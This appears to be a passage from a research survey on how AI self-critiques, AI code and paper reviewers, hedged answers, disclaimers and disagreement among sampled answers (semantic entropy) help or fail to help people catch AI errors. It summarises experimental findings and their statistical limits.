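OpenAI's later reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, and its comments have much more effect. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day outside OpenAI.

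The same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so some of these reviews are close to self-critiques. When OpenAI's Codex had written the whole change, 46% of the reviewer's comments led to edits to the code, compared with 53% when people had written it. In a separate test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer also found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in people's code. Trębacz and colleagues still regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both, and the bugs in one kind of code may be harder to find than those in the other.

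Some published rates are higher because they count comments marked as resolved. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on GitHub. Developers had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. But a developer can do this without changing anything, and *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that closing a discussion doesn't establish that anyone has repaired the fault.

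An unresolved comment may also have been useful. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment or fixed the problem without marking the comment as resolved. In another 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberately written that way. In 67, the comment was wrong. But these discussions are unusual, because about 93% of the 15,652 unresolved comments received no reply. The record doesn't show whether developers considered and rejected those comments or never read them.

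Developers say that false alarms make them stop reading an AI reviewer's comments. One interviewee in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described being "flooded with false positives", starting to ignore the feedback, and then missing real issues. Trębacz and colleagues limit their reviewer's comments because, they argue, people will bypass a noisy tool. This is plausible, but it rests on people's accounts of their own behaviour. A direct test would give developers different numbers of false alarms and count how many real bugs they missed.

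A reviewer that comments less often creates a different risk. Trębacz and colleagues caution that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. OpenAI's reviewer, for example, comments on only 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex.

Some developers already rely on AI review to catch routine faults. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those asked, 71% said that their own reviewing had shifted towards broader questions such as a program's design and purpose. Interviewees who trusted AI review to catch many defects felt more comfortable making this shift. This division of labour is sensible if the AI finds most of the small bugs, but those it misses may then get no human attention. Developers who used AI review also reported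 no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes.

### AI reviews of research papers

Research papers are harder to judge than code because reviewers must also decide whether the work is new and important. The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 submissions, in less than a day and for under a dollar per paper. The system examined each paper in five stages, drafted a review, criticised its own draft and revised it. The AI review appeared alongside at least two human reviews and gave no score or recommendation.

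In a voluntary survey, committee members agreed in 46.6% of responses that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and disagreed in 21.3%. They agreed in 49.4% of responses that it had missed points a human would probably have caught, and disagreed in 14.0%. Respondents overall, including authors, rated AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but also more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasize minor issues.

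These figures are opinions and don't measure how many real faults the reviews found. The committee had more than 28,000 members but gave only 1,434 responses about AI reviews, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Checking the opinions would also be difficult. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that no one can reliably establish a paper's novelty or importance at the time of review, and that even technical errors may be discovered only later.

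Committee members said in only 13.8% of responses that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and in 55.6% that it had not. Reviewers may have been right to keep their views if the AI's points were minor or the human reviews had already raised them. They may also have dismissed serious problems. Nobody can tell whether this was appropriate reliance or underreliance without knowing which criticisms were correct.

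In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues measured how well the system finds faults. They used a language model to plant 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference, and another model to judge whether each review identified the planted error. The full system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt asking for a review. They did not count invented flaws or involve human reviewers. The final reviews left out some errors that the system had already noticed. The stage that assessed a paper's significance caught 53% of the errors planted in that category, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%.

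## Short critiques and admissions of doubt shown beside an answer

Unlike the evaluators and reviewers in the earlier experiments, someone using an AI's answer may read a warning only if it looks worth the time. Several experiments have tested short warnings on such users.

### Provocations in a shortlisting task

Microsoft researchers use "provocations" to mean short texts that point out the risks, biases or limits of an AI suggestion, or propose alternatives. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, built them into a spreadsheet tool that helps people shortlist items. The user types a goal, and a language model suggests factors for ranking the rows. A language model also writes the provocations, which are at most two sentences long and can appear in a yellow box with each suggestion. For example, the tool might suggest favouring grant applications with specific proposals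 and warn that more detail does not guarantee success.

The study had 24 participants, nearly all experienced spreadsheet users, and half of the participants saw provocations. In a 90-minute session, each person thought aloud while either choosing charities to fund, with priority for children, or picking films for a "family movie night of bad movies".

Some participants acted on the provocations. One realized a search needed more keywords. Another had treated box-office takings as important, but gave other factors more weight after a provocation confused them. A third noticed they had been assuming that larger grants do proportionately more good. Others got little from the provocations. One was used to "seeing fluff (warning) text and ignoring it", and another said the provocations only reflected what they already knew.

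The measurements show much less than the quotations do. People with provocations performed 155 actions in the tool, compared with 152 for people without them. Shortlists varied more from person to person in the provocation group. The researchers regard this as a good sign because AI help tends to make people's work more alike, but the difference could have been due to chance. With 12 people in each group, the study had a 47% chance of detecting even a large effect.

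The study could not have shown whether provocations help people catch mistakes, even with a larger sample. The researchers told participants that there was no correct shortlist, so there was no way to count how many bad suggestions people accepted or how many good ones they rejected. The group without yellow boxes may also have had some provocation, which would make the comparison between the groups less reliable. In the charity task, two of the suggested factors relied on data that the spreadsheet did not contain, and several participants took these factors as provocations.

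### Questions about an AI's plan

Users can skip a provocation. In July and August 2025, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which people had to answer questions before continuing. The questions were about execution plans, the lists of steps that many AI tools now propose before doing a job.

The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. Each draft was based on its plan. Two of the plans were sound. The other three each had one planted error (a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed the exercise for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers then checked whether the feedback identified the planted error.

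| Group | People | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose a step and say what the AI must have assumed, using options written by GPT-4o or one's own words |
| What-if | 50 | Choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | The assumptions exercise, then the what-if exercise |

The assumptions group had the lowest rates of both overreliance and underreliance. Overreliance was highest in the what-if group, and underreliance was highest in the group with no prompt.

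After correction for the number of comparisons, only the assumptions and what-if groups differed significantly in overreliance (p = 0.008) and overall accuracy (p = 0.04), and no groups differed significantly in underreliance. Ghosh and colleagues therefore showed that the assumptions exercise worked better than the what-if exercise, but not that it worked better than no exercise. People in the assumptions group were more likely than those in the no-prompt group to change their rating of the work (p = 0.03), but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks.

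From a similar adjustment to the accuracy results, the researchers concluded that the advantage for assumptions was not "driven by a uniform main effect". The adjusted figures are hard to interpret. Adjusted accuracy was 33% for assumptions, 42% for both exercises, 52% for no prompt and 58% for what-if. This is the exact reverse of the unadjusted order, although the researchers describe the two as consistent. In the adjusted analysis, people also did better on the plans with errors, whereas in the unadjusted results they did worse.

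One possible explanation is that the analysis predicted mistakes instead of correct judgments. In that case, 33% would be an error rate, and the assumptions exercise would again have the best result. Even so, the difference between the assumptions exercise and no prompt was not significant after correction (p = 0.33).

Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not reliably reduce their errors. A company that chose a warning by asking users which one they liked could easily choose an ineffective one.

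### "I'm not sure, but..."

A model can also admit doubt without naming a fault. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers that the researchers had adapted from replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from a fictional search assistant. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Everyone could search the web, and the AI's answers came with links to sources.

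In two of the groups, half the answers opened with an admission of doubt. One group saw first-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the doubt gave no information about which answers were wrong.

| | No AI | AI without doubt | AI with impersonal doubt | AI with first-person doubt |
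|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Correct final answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

Compared with plain answers, first-person doubt significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The effects of impersonal doubt were about half as large and could have been chance. The two wordings did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't show that the word "I" makes the difference, but they did differ in how much people wanted to use the system afterwards. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, impersonal doubt had the larger effect on agreement, lowering it from 84.7% to 70.9%. First-person doubt lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant.

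Doubt expressed at random can still help because it makes people check. People reported doing their own web search in 34% of cases when the answer was hedged in the first person, compared with 23% when it was unhedged. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the extra checking often helped.

An exploratory analysis separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The figures are the percentages of final answers that were correct.

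| | AI right, no doubt | AI right, doubt | AI wrong, no doubt | AI wrong, doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |
| Group that never saw doubt | 88.5% | – | 33.0% | – |

The AI's expressions of doubt reduced overreliance, but much of it remained. Even when the AI hedged a wrong answer, people answered correctly only about half the time, compared with 64.7% for people who had no AI. Expressing doubt also did harm when the AI was right, and did more when the wording was impersonal.

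That loss of correct answers would matter more with a more accurate model. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of questions, hedges at random, and people react as they did here. For every 100 answers it hedges in the first person, people would lose 2.7 correct final answers and gain 0.8. With impersonal wording, they would lose 10.5 and gain 1.5. Showing an accurate model's doubt is therefore worthwhile only if the model hedges its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

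How strongly the doubt is worded also matters. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I am sure it's". People agreed with the medical answers far more often after a similar admission of doubt. This may be partly because those answers went on to give an explanation with sources, and because people working without AI reached the same answer 58% of the time.

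Users may also doubt an answer and still accept it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a chatbot's replies and recorded how 77 people worked with it. One pattern among people who relied on the chatbot far too much was to hesitate, ask it a follow-up question and then accept the false information. A warning may therefore do little good if users respond by asking the same model for reassurance.

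### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a missing answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured both the errors that warnings prevent and the good advice that people reject because of them. The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the LSAT advice right about half the time.

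One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a fixed disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw red highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The last group's advice left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the argument or calculation.

The table uses RAIR, the rate of taking good advice, and RSR, the rate of resisting bad advice. For the jars, advice counted as good if it was closer to the true number than the person's own estimate, and any move towards the AI's number counted as taking the advice.

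| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT: took good advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| LSAT: resisted bad advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Jars: took good advice | 91% | 91% | 93% | 67% |
| Jars: resisted bad advice | 15% | 22% | 23% | 43% |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer both made people significantly better at resisting bad LSAT advice. People also took good advice less often with these two displays, but neither drop was significant. In the jar task, leaving out the answer increased people's willingness to resist bad advice by 28 percentage points and reduced their willingness to take good advice by 24. Highlighting also reduced the share of people in that task who adopted a helpful estimate in full, from 47% with plain advice to 30%.

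The disclaimer did best on the LSAT questions. People who saw it took good advice 1.62 times as often as bad advice, compared with 1.17 times for people who saw plain advice (p = 0.04). This evidence is weak because Bo and colleagues made 36 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars. Participants saw only four pieces of advice in about ten minutes, too few to show whether they would stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes.

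None of the warnings significantly changed how many LSAT questions people got right. One reason is that the researchers' version of RSR counts resisting bad advice as a success even when the person's own answer was also wrong. Participants got only 36% of the questions right by themselves, so resisting the AI often meant keeping one wrong answer instead of taking another. Across all four LSAT groups, participants' confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to take the advice than after a right one.

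### Specific critiques and general warnings

None of these experiments compared a specific critique with a general warning on the same answers. Drosos and colleagues compared specific critiques with nothing, and Kim and colleagues compared two general admissions of doubt with nothing. Bo and colleagues came closest, because highlighting points to particular words, but users can't tell from it what might be wrong with them. A model can give a word a low probability just because there were other ways to phrase the sentence.

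The disclaimer may have helped by prompting people to check the reasoning themselves, since an identical sentence beside every answer cannot show which answers are wrong. An LSAT question contains everything needed to solve it, so a careful second reading can expose bad advice. The same disclaimer made no clear difference when people estimated the number of beans in a jar, where they could not see all the beans to count them. If this explanation is right, general warnings should help mainly when users already know how to check an answer.

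A specific critique can help users who wouldn't notice a problem themselves more than a general reminder would. One participant in the shortlisting study had not considered that a new charity has had no time to build up a record until they read a provocation about past performance. Specific critiques also helped the evaluators in OpenAI's summary experiment. But a specific critique can also mislead. A cook who reads an invented flaw about stuffed birds may reject a correct temperature. A reminder to check a reliable source would be less likely to cause that mistake.

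The advantage of a specific critique therefore depends on how often it names the real fault, so an experiment would have to vary the critique's accuracy. It could show people the same right and wrong answers with a disclaimer, an accurate critique or an invented flaw, and measure RAIR and RSR for each.

### Whether admitting small faults makes the rest look checked

A true self-critique could still mislead people by what it leaves out. Suppose the only flaw listed in the critique of the 63 °C chicken answer is that the answer should mention letting the meat rest. The cook might take this as a sign that the model has also checked the temperature. The risk is realistic because critiques often concern minor points. It also applies to models trained to report their own violations.

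None of these experiments tested whether this happens, but the questionnaires from the shortlisting study hint that it might. People who had seen provocations agreed less that they had considered whether the AI might be wrong, averaging 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the other group (p = 0.039). They also agreed less that they needed to understand the data, and more that the system "provides security". Drosos and colleagues see this as a possible sign that people relied too much on the provocations themselves.

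The hint is weak because only 3 of the 30 questions about reflection showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce one or two. Provocations may also have made people judge themselves more strictly by showing them how much they had failed to consider. One participant had the opposite reaction and wanted to go back over the whole list in case there was "something the AI didn't ask me".

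The medical experiment allows a rough check of the related idea that doubt about some answers makes the others look safer. One participant reported this reasoning: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." If many people had reasoned this way, those who saw some hedged answers should have done worse than people who never saw any doubt on questions where the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge. They did not. The first-person group got 43.6% of these questions right and the impersonal group 32.8%, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw doubt. These figures come from separate exploratory analyses, so small differences between them mean little.

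Doubt about one medical answer is also a poor stand-in for a critique of part of an answer. The hedges gave readers no reason to think the other seven answers had been checked, whereas a list of small faults suggests that the model has checked the whole text. Such a list could make readers trust the rest of the answer more, but an admitted fault could also make them suspicious of it. First-person doubt made people less willing to use the system at all.

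A direct test would plant one serious error in each answer. Some people would see the answer alone, some would see it with a critique of a trivial fault, and some with a critique of the serious error. If fewer people caught the serious error after reading about the trivial fault than after reading no critique, the critique of the trivial fault would have made the answer more misleading.

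## How well disagreement among samples predicts error

Disagreement among sampled answers can warn of an error that the model fails to describe in a self-critique, because a model that doesn't know something often answers differently each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned this tendency into a score in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024).

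### From ten answers to one number

The method has three steps:

1. A program sends the same question to the model several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples at a temperature of 1.
2. The program groups the answers by meaning. For each pair that it compares, a language model judges whether each answer implies the other, given the question. If both do, they go into the same group.
3. The program takes each group's share of the answers, p, and adds up the shares as follows:

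H = −Σ p ln p

H is the semantic entropy. The main version of the method weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. This simpler version only counts answers, so it also works with models whose makers don't reveal those probabilities, and it performed about as well.

Suppose a model answers the chicken question ten times. Six answers mean 74 °C, three mean 63 °C and one means 71 °C.

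H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

With ten answers, H ranges from 0, when they all mean the same thing, to about 2.30, when they all differ in meaning. The sample agreement here is 60%, but that figure doesn't reflect how the other four answers are spread. If those four had each named a different temperature, H would have risen to 1.23, while agreement would still have been 60%.

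Grouping by meaning matters because the six correct answers might be worded differently, such as "74 °C", "165 °F" and "Cook it to 74 degrees". A program that compared wordings could count ten different answers and report 2.30, even if all ten meant 74 °C. Two answers in a group have to imply each other because a precise answer can imply a vague one without following from it, as "74 °C" implies "above 70 °C".

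The score can miss an error that every sample repeats, and it can be high when the samples give different but acceptable answers. If all ten answers are 63 °C, which would leave the chicken undercooked, H is 0, the best possible score and the same as for ten correct answers. If the cook instead asks for a herb that goes with chicken and gets thyme four times, rosemary three times, tarragon twice and sage once, H is 1.28, which is worse than the score for the split over temperature, even though any of these herbs would be fine.

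### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple mathematics. Each model also answered each question once at a low temperature, and the researchers tested whether the score could predict which of these answers were wrong.

The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as less certain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

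| Method | How it works | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Measures the spread over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Shows the model its sampled answers and asks whether the likeliest one is true | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy | Measures the spread over wordings | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | Predicts errors from the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Disagreement among repeated samples predicted errors better than asking the model whether its own answer was correct, a method called P(True), although P(True) seemed to improve as models got larger.

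The method also worked on longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, and a program broke the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The method marked a claim as doubtful if those answers and the original claim disagreed widely. This again predicted errors better than asking GPT-4 directly.

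Later results with small models are more mixed. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B on trivia but only 0.65 for Qwen3 4B on medical questions. Grouping by meaning may add little when answers are very short. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) found that counting shared words did about as well on trivia, but the models got at most 12 of 200 questions right, so the comparison is imprecise.

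### Wrong answers that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. They said the method doesn't cover wrong answers that a model gives every time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong low-temperature answer. Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. So as models improve, a growing share of their errors may occur even when all the samples agree.

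In tests on four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers were inconsistent. When they were consistent, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is often worse than guessing. Such low scores are almost unavoidable, because the samples agree on a consistent error but disagree on some correct answers. P(True), which asks the model to judge its own answer, fell less, to between 0.53 and 0.75. It can therefore reveal some errors that repeated sampling can't, even though repeated sampling did better overall in 2024.

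A model that learned something false in training may repeat the error in every sample and in its self-critique. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions as one possible cause of repeated errors, but did not test this.

The model may also misread the question. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry problem on which four models all answered 1,900 kJ/mol, following the usual convention of reporting energy per mole. The expected answer was 11.44 kJ/g, the same quantity per gram. In multiple-choice tests, the position of an option can also produce agreement. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options on 48 science questions, and the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer fell from 50% to 29%, although the size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions.

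Missing context can have the same effect. If the cook asks how hot "the meat" should get and forgets to say it is chicken, the model may assume beef and answer 63 °C ten times. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested this by removing key details from 539 questions, so that nobody could answer them without asking for more information. The five models almost never asked and usually answered as if only one interpretation were possible. Uncertainty scores were lower for these answers than for ordinary wrong answers.

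### Reasoning models

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight such models 1,037 past LSAT questions and sampled five answers to each. The six stronger models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions. Taking the most common answer raised their accuracy by less than two percentage points, and Ku concluded that their errors were too consistent for this method to correct.

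The same figures are more encouraging if the goal is to warn users about possible errors. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 questions. On 18 of them, the other samples outvoted it, so a user who saw all five answers would have seen the disagreement. The counts below are calculated from Ku's percentages. They are ranges because Ku doesn't report how many of the other ten wrong answers were shared by all five samples.

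| GPT-5's five answers | Questions | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 962 | 0 to 10 (at most 1%) |
| Some disagree | 75 | 18 to 28 (24% to 37%) |

This warning is useful because it flags only 7% of the questions and catches at least 18 of the 28 errors. It would have worked less well for DeepSeek-R1, whose other samples outvoted only 9 of about 30 wrong first answers. These older questions may have been in the models' training data, but the models did about as well on a newer test that could not have been.

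Agreement predicted correctness much less well in Ding's study. A class of 53 students drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, which do not reason at length before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, about 65% of the remaining cases, and 52% of cases overall. These error rates depend on the official answers, some of which may be mistaken.

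Ding also ran a small check on Claude models that reason internally, with ten samples on each of 48 questions. Again, the model whose samples agreed most was not the most accurate. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached that level of agreement.

These studies compare different models, so they can't show whether reasoning itself makes errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. For each problem, he calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match:

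C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give answer a. If a model gives five wrong answers, three of them "12" and two "15", C is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4), or 0.4.

Reasoning raised C for both models on all five sets of problems. For Qwen3-32B, C rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond. But reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which most samples were wrong fell from 37% to 14% on average. So a reasoning model gives fewer wrong answers, but they are harder to spot by asking again.

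Confidence scores did little to fix this. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to samples with higher confidence scores, and none reliably beat a plain count. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers.

More recent models can also be consistently wrong. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 acted as judges in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), 60% of their 2,014 wrong verdicts were among those they gave most consistently. Agreement among samples still helps predict error, but its usefulness ranges from high on the LSAT to very low on GPQA, and users can't tell from the level of agreement alone how useful it is in their case.

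### Disagreement when nothing is wrong

False alarms arise when a question has several correct answers. Goloburda and colleagues rewrote questions to accept any one of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." A model that names the Royalists half the time and the Parliamentarians the other half has a semantic entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, but is never wrong. N equally likely correct answers give an entropy of ln N, so a model that gives a wider range of correct answers can look less certain.

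Each method was scored on how well it ranked answers from most to least trustworthy, where 0 is a random order and 1 is perfect. All 16 methods tested scored lower on questions with several correct answers than on questions with only one. Semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429. A model's stated confidence, one of the best methods on single-answer questions, fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262.

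Answers can also differ only in precision. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a likely error. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) identifies the same problem with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century".

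Software can reduce these false alarms by taking into account whether a question is ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding this information made uncertainty scores better at predicting errors. People may need less help when they can read the answers themselves. For example, a cook who sees the answers "thyme" and "rosemary" knows that both are fine, which a score of 1.28 wouldn't show.

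### Asking a different model

One model can repeat the same mistake in every sample, so one remedy is to sample several models. This helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently made the same error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error on only 9.6% of them.

Other measurements show much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on the other (13% expected by chance). More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

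These findings are compatible because the 60% covers only questions both models got wrong. Suppose a second model is also wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It would then repeat 30 of every 100 errors by the first model and contradict the other 70. Multiple-choice tests also offer few wrong answers, whereas Tan and colleagues used free-text answers and required the second model to repeat the error in every sample.

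Newer models still share errors. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 agreed on wrong statements more often than expected by chance on all three of its datasets. In Ding's small test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used leading models as judges and found that changing provider did not make their errors more independent. The average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

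Choosing models that write differently may help somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a compression program to measure how many patterns the texts of 38 models shared. They scored how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers, with 0 meaning no more often than chance. The score averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, which is still above chance.

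Adding models can also make the most common answer worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A user who saw every answer would nearly always have seen the right one, but sometimes more models would have agreed on a wrong one.

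### What a user can infer

When a question has only one right answer, conflicting answers can't all be correct. If ten answers split 6, 3 and 1, at least four are wrong. A user can conclude this without knowing the model's track record. Disagreement doesn't show that the displayed answer is wrong, though. On the LSAT, GPT-5's first answer was still right on at least 63% of the questions where its samples disagreed, so disagreement is a reason to check the answer rather than reject it.

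Agreement among sampled answers does not guarantee that they are correct, since ten matching answers may all be wrong. How well agreement predicts correctness depends on how often the model makes consistent errors on that kind of question, which users seldom know.

Drawing more samples doesn't show whether the answer is correct. A hundred answers of 63 °C would establish that the model nearly always gives that answer, not that it is the right temperature for chicken. A matching answer from another company's model is somewhat better evidence, but it is weaker than a second independent opinion because both models may have learned the same mistake. The cook has good reason to look up the temperature when the answers conflict, and shouldn't skip looking it up just because they agree.

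## Readers given contradictory answers

Readers who see a model give conflicting answers might choose whichever answer sounds better or appears more often, or stop trusting the model altogether, rather than treat the conflict as a reason to check. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about the same question and tested what they believed afterwards.

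### Five ways two answers can differ

To see how a chatbot's answers vary, the researchers first asked ChatGPT 20 questions, each one twice. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The researchers then followed up one reply by rewording the question and the other by asking if the reply was correct. This produced 60 pairs of responses, with five types of difference.

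| Type | What differs |
|---|---|
| Main answer | One response names China as the biggest spender on international tourism, the other the United States |
| Detail volume | Same answer, but one response has more supporting details |
| Detail content | Same answer, but different details, such as coffee's place in American daily life or its role in American history |
| Detail expansion | Same answer and details, but one response says more about some of them |
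| Paraphrasing | Only the wording |

Paraphrasing was the most common type, and semantic entropy is designed not to count it. Lee and colleagues chose conflicts between main answers for their main experiment, which they expected to affect readers most.

### One question and fourteen groups

Participants had to say which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Only about 20% of people in a pilot study answered correctly. ChatGPT's answer was sometimes the United Kingdom, which is correct, and sometimes Germany. The researchers took one passage with each answer and edited the two to make the same points about different countries. ChatGPT then paraphrased them, which gave three correct passages and three incorrect ones.

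Each display showed one, two or three passages, and each passage was either right or wrong. Counting different orders separately, there were two displays with one passage, four with two and eight with three, or 14 in all. A separate group of 18 people saw each display. Eight of the groups saw passages that disagreed.

Participants first gave their own answer. They then read the passages, answered three questions about them and rated, on a seven-point scale, how capable the AI seemed. They could not search for information.

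Lee and colleagues use "comprehension" to mean the share of the three questions that people answered correctly. The name is slightly misleading because people had to give the main answer again for the first question, and only the United Kingdom counted as correct. Someone who read only wrong passages and understood them perfectly would have got that question wrong, so the score partly measures whether people ended up with the right answer.

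### Lower ratings and a doubtful gain in comprehension

People who saw conflicting passages thought the AI was less capable. In a regression that held other factors constant, inconsistency had small estimated effects, lowering perceived capability by 0.16 standard deviations and raising comprehension by 0.13. In separate analyses, perceived capability fell with two passages and with three, but comprehension rose only with two.

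Some participants seemed to read more carefully. One said the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". But another, who had read three passages, was confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Lee and colleagues suggest that seeing three passages led people to follow the majority and perhaps to skim. They recommend showing two answers when a model is less reliable and one when it is right more than 90% of the time.

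The evidence for the comprehension gain is weaker than it looks, because before any adjustment, people scored about the same whether or not their passages agreed. That comparison was already fair. In both the agreeing and disagreeing groups of passages, half of the passages were correct on average, and half of the groups began with a correct passage.

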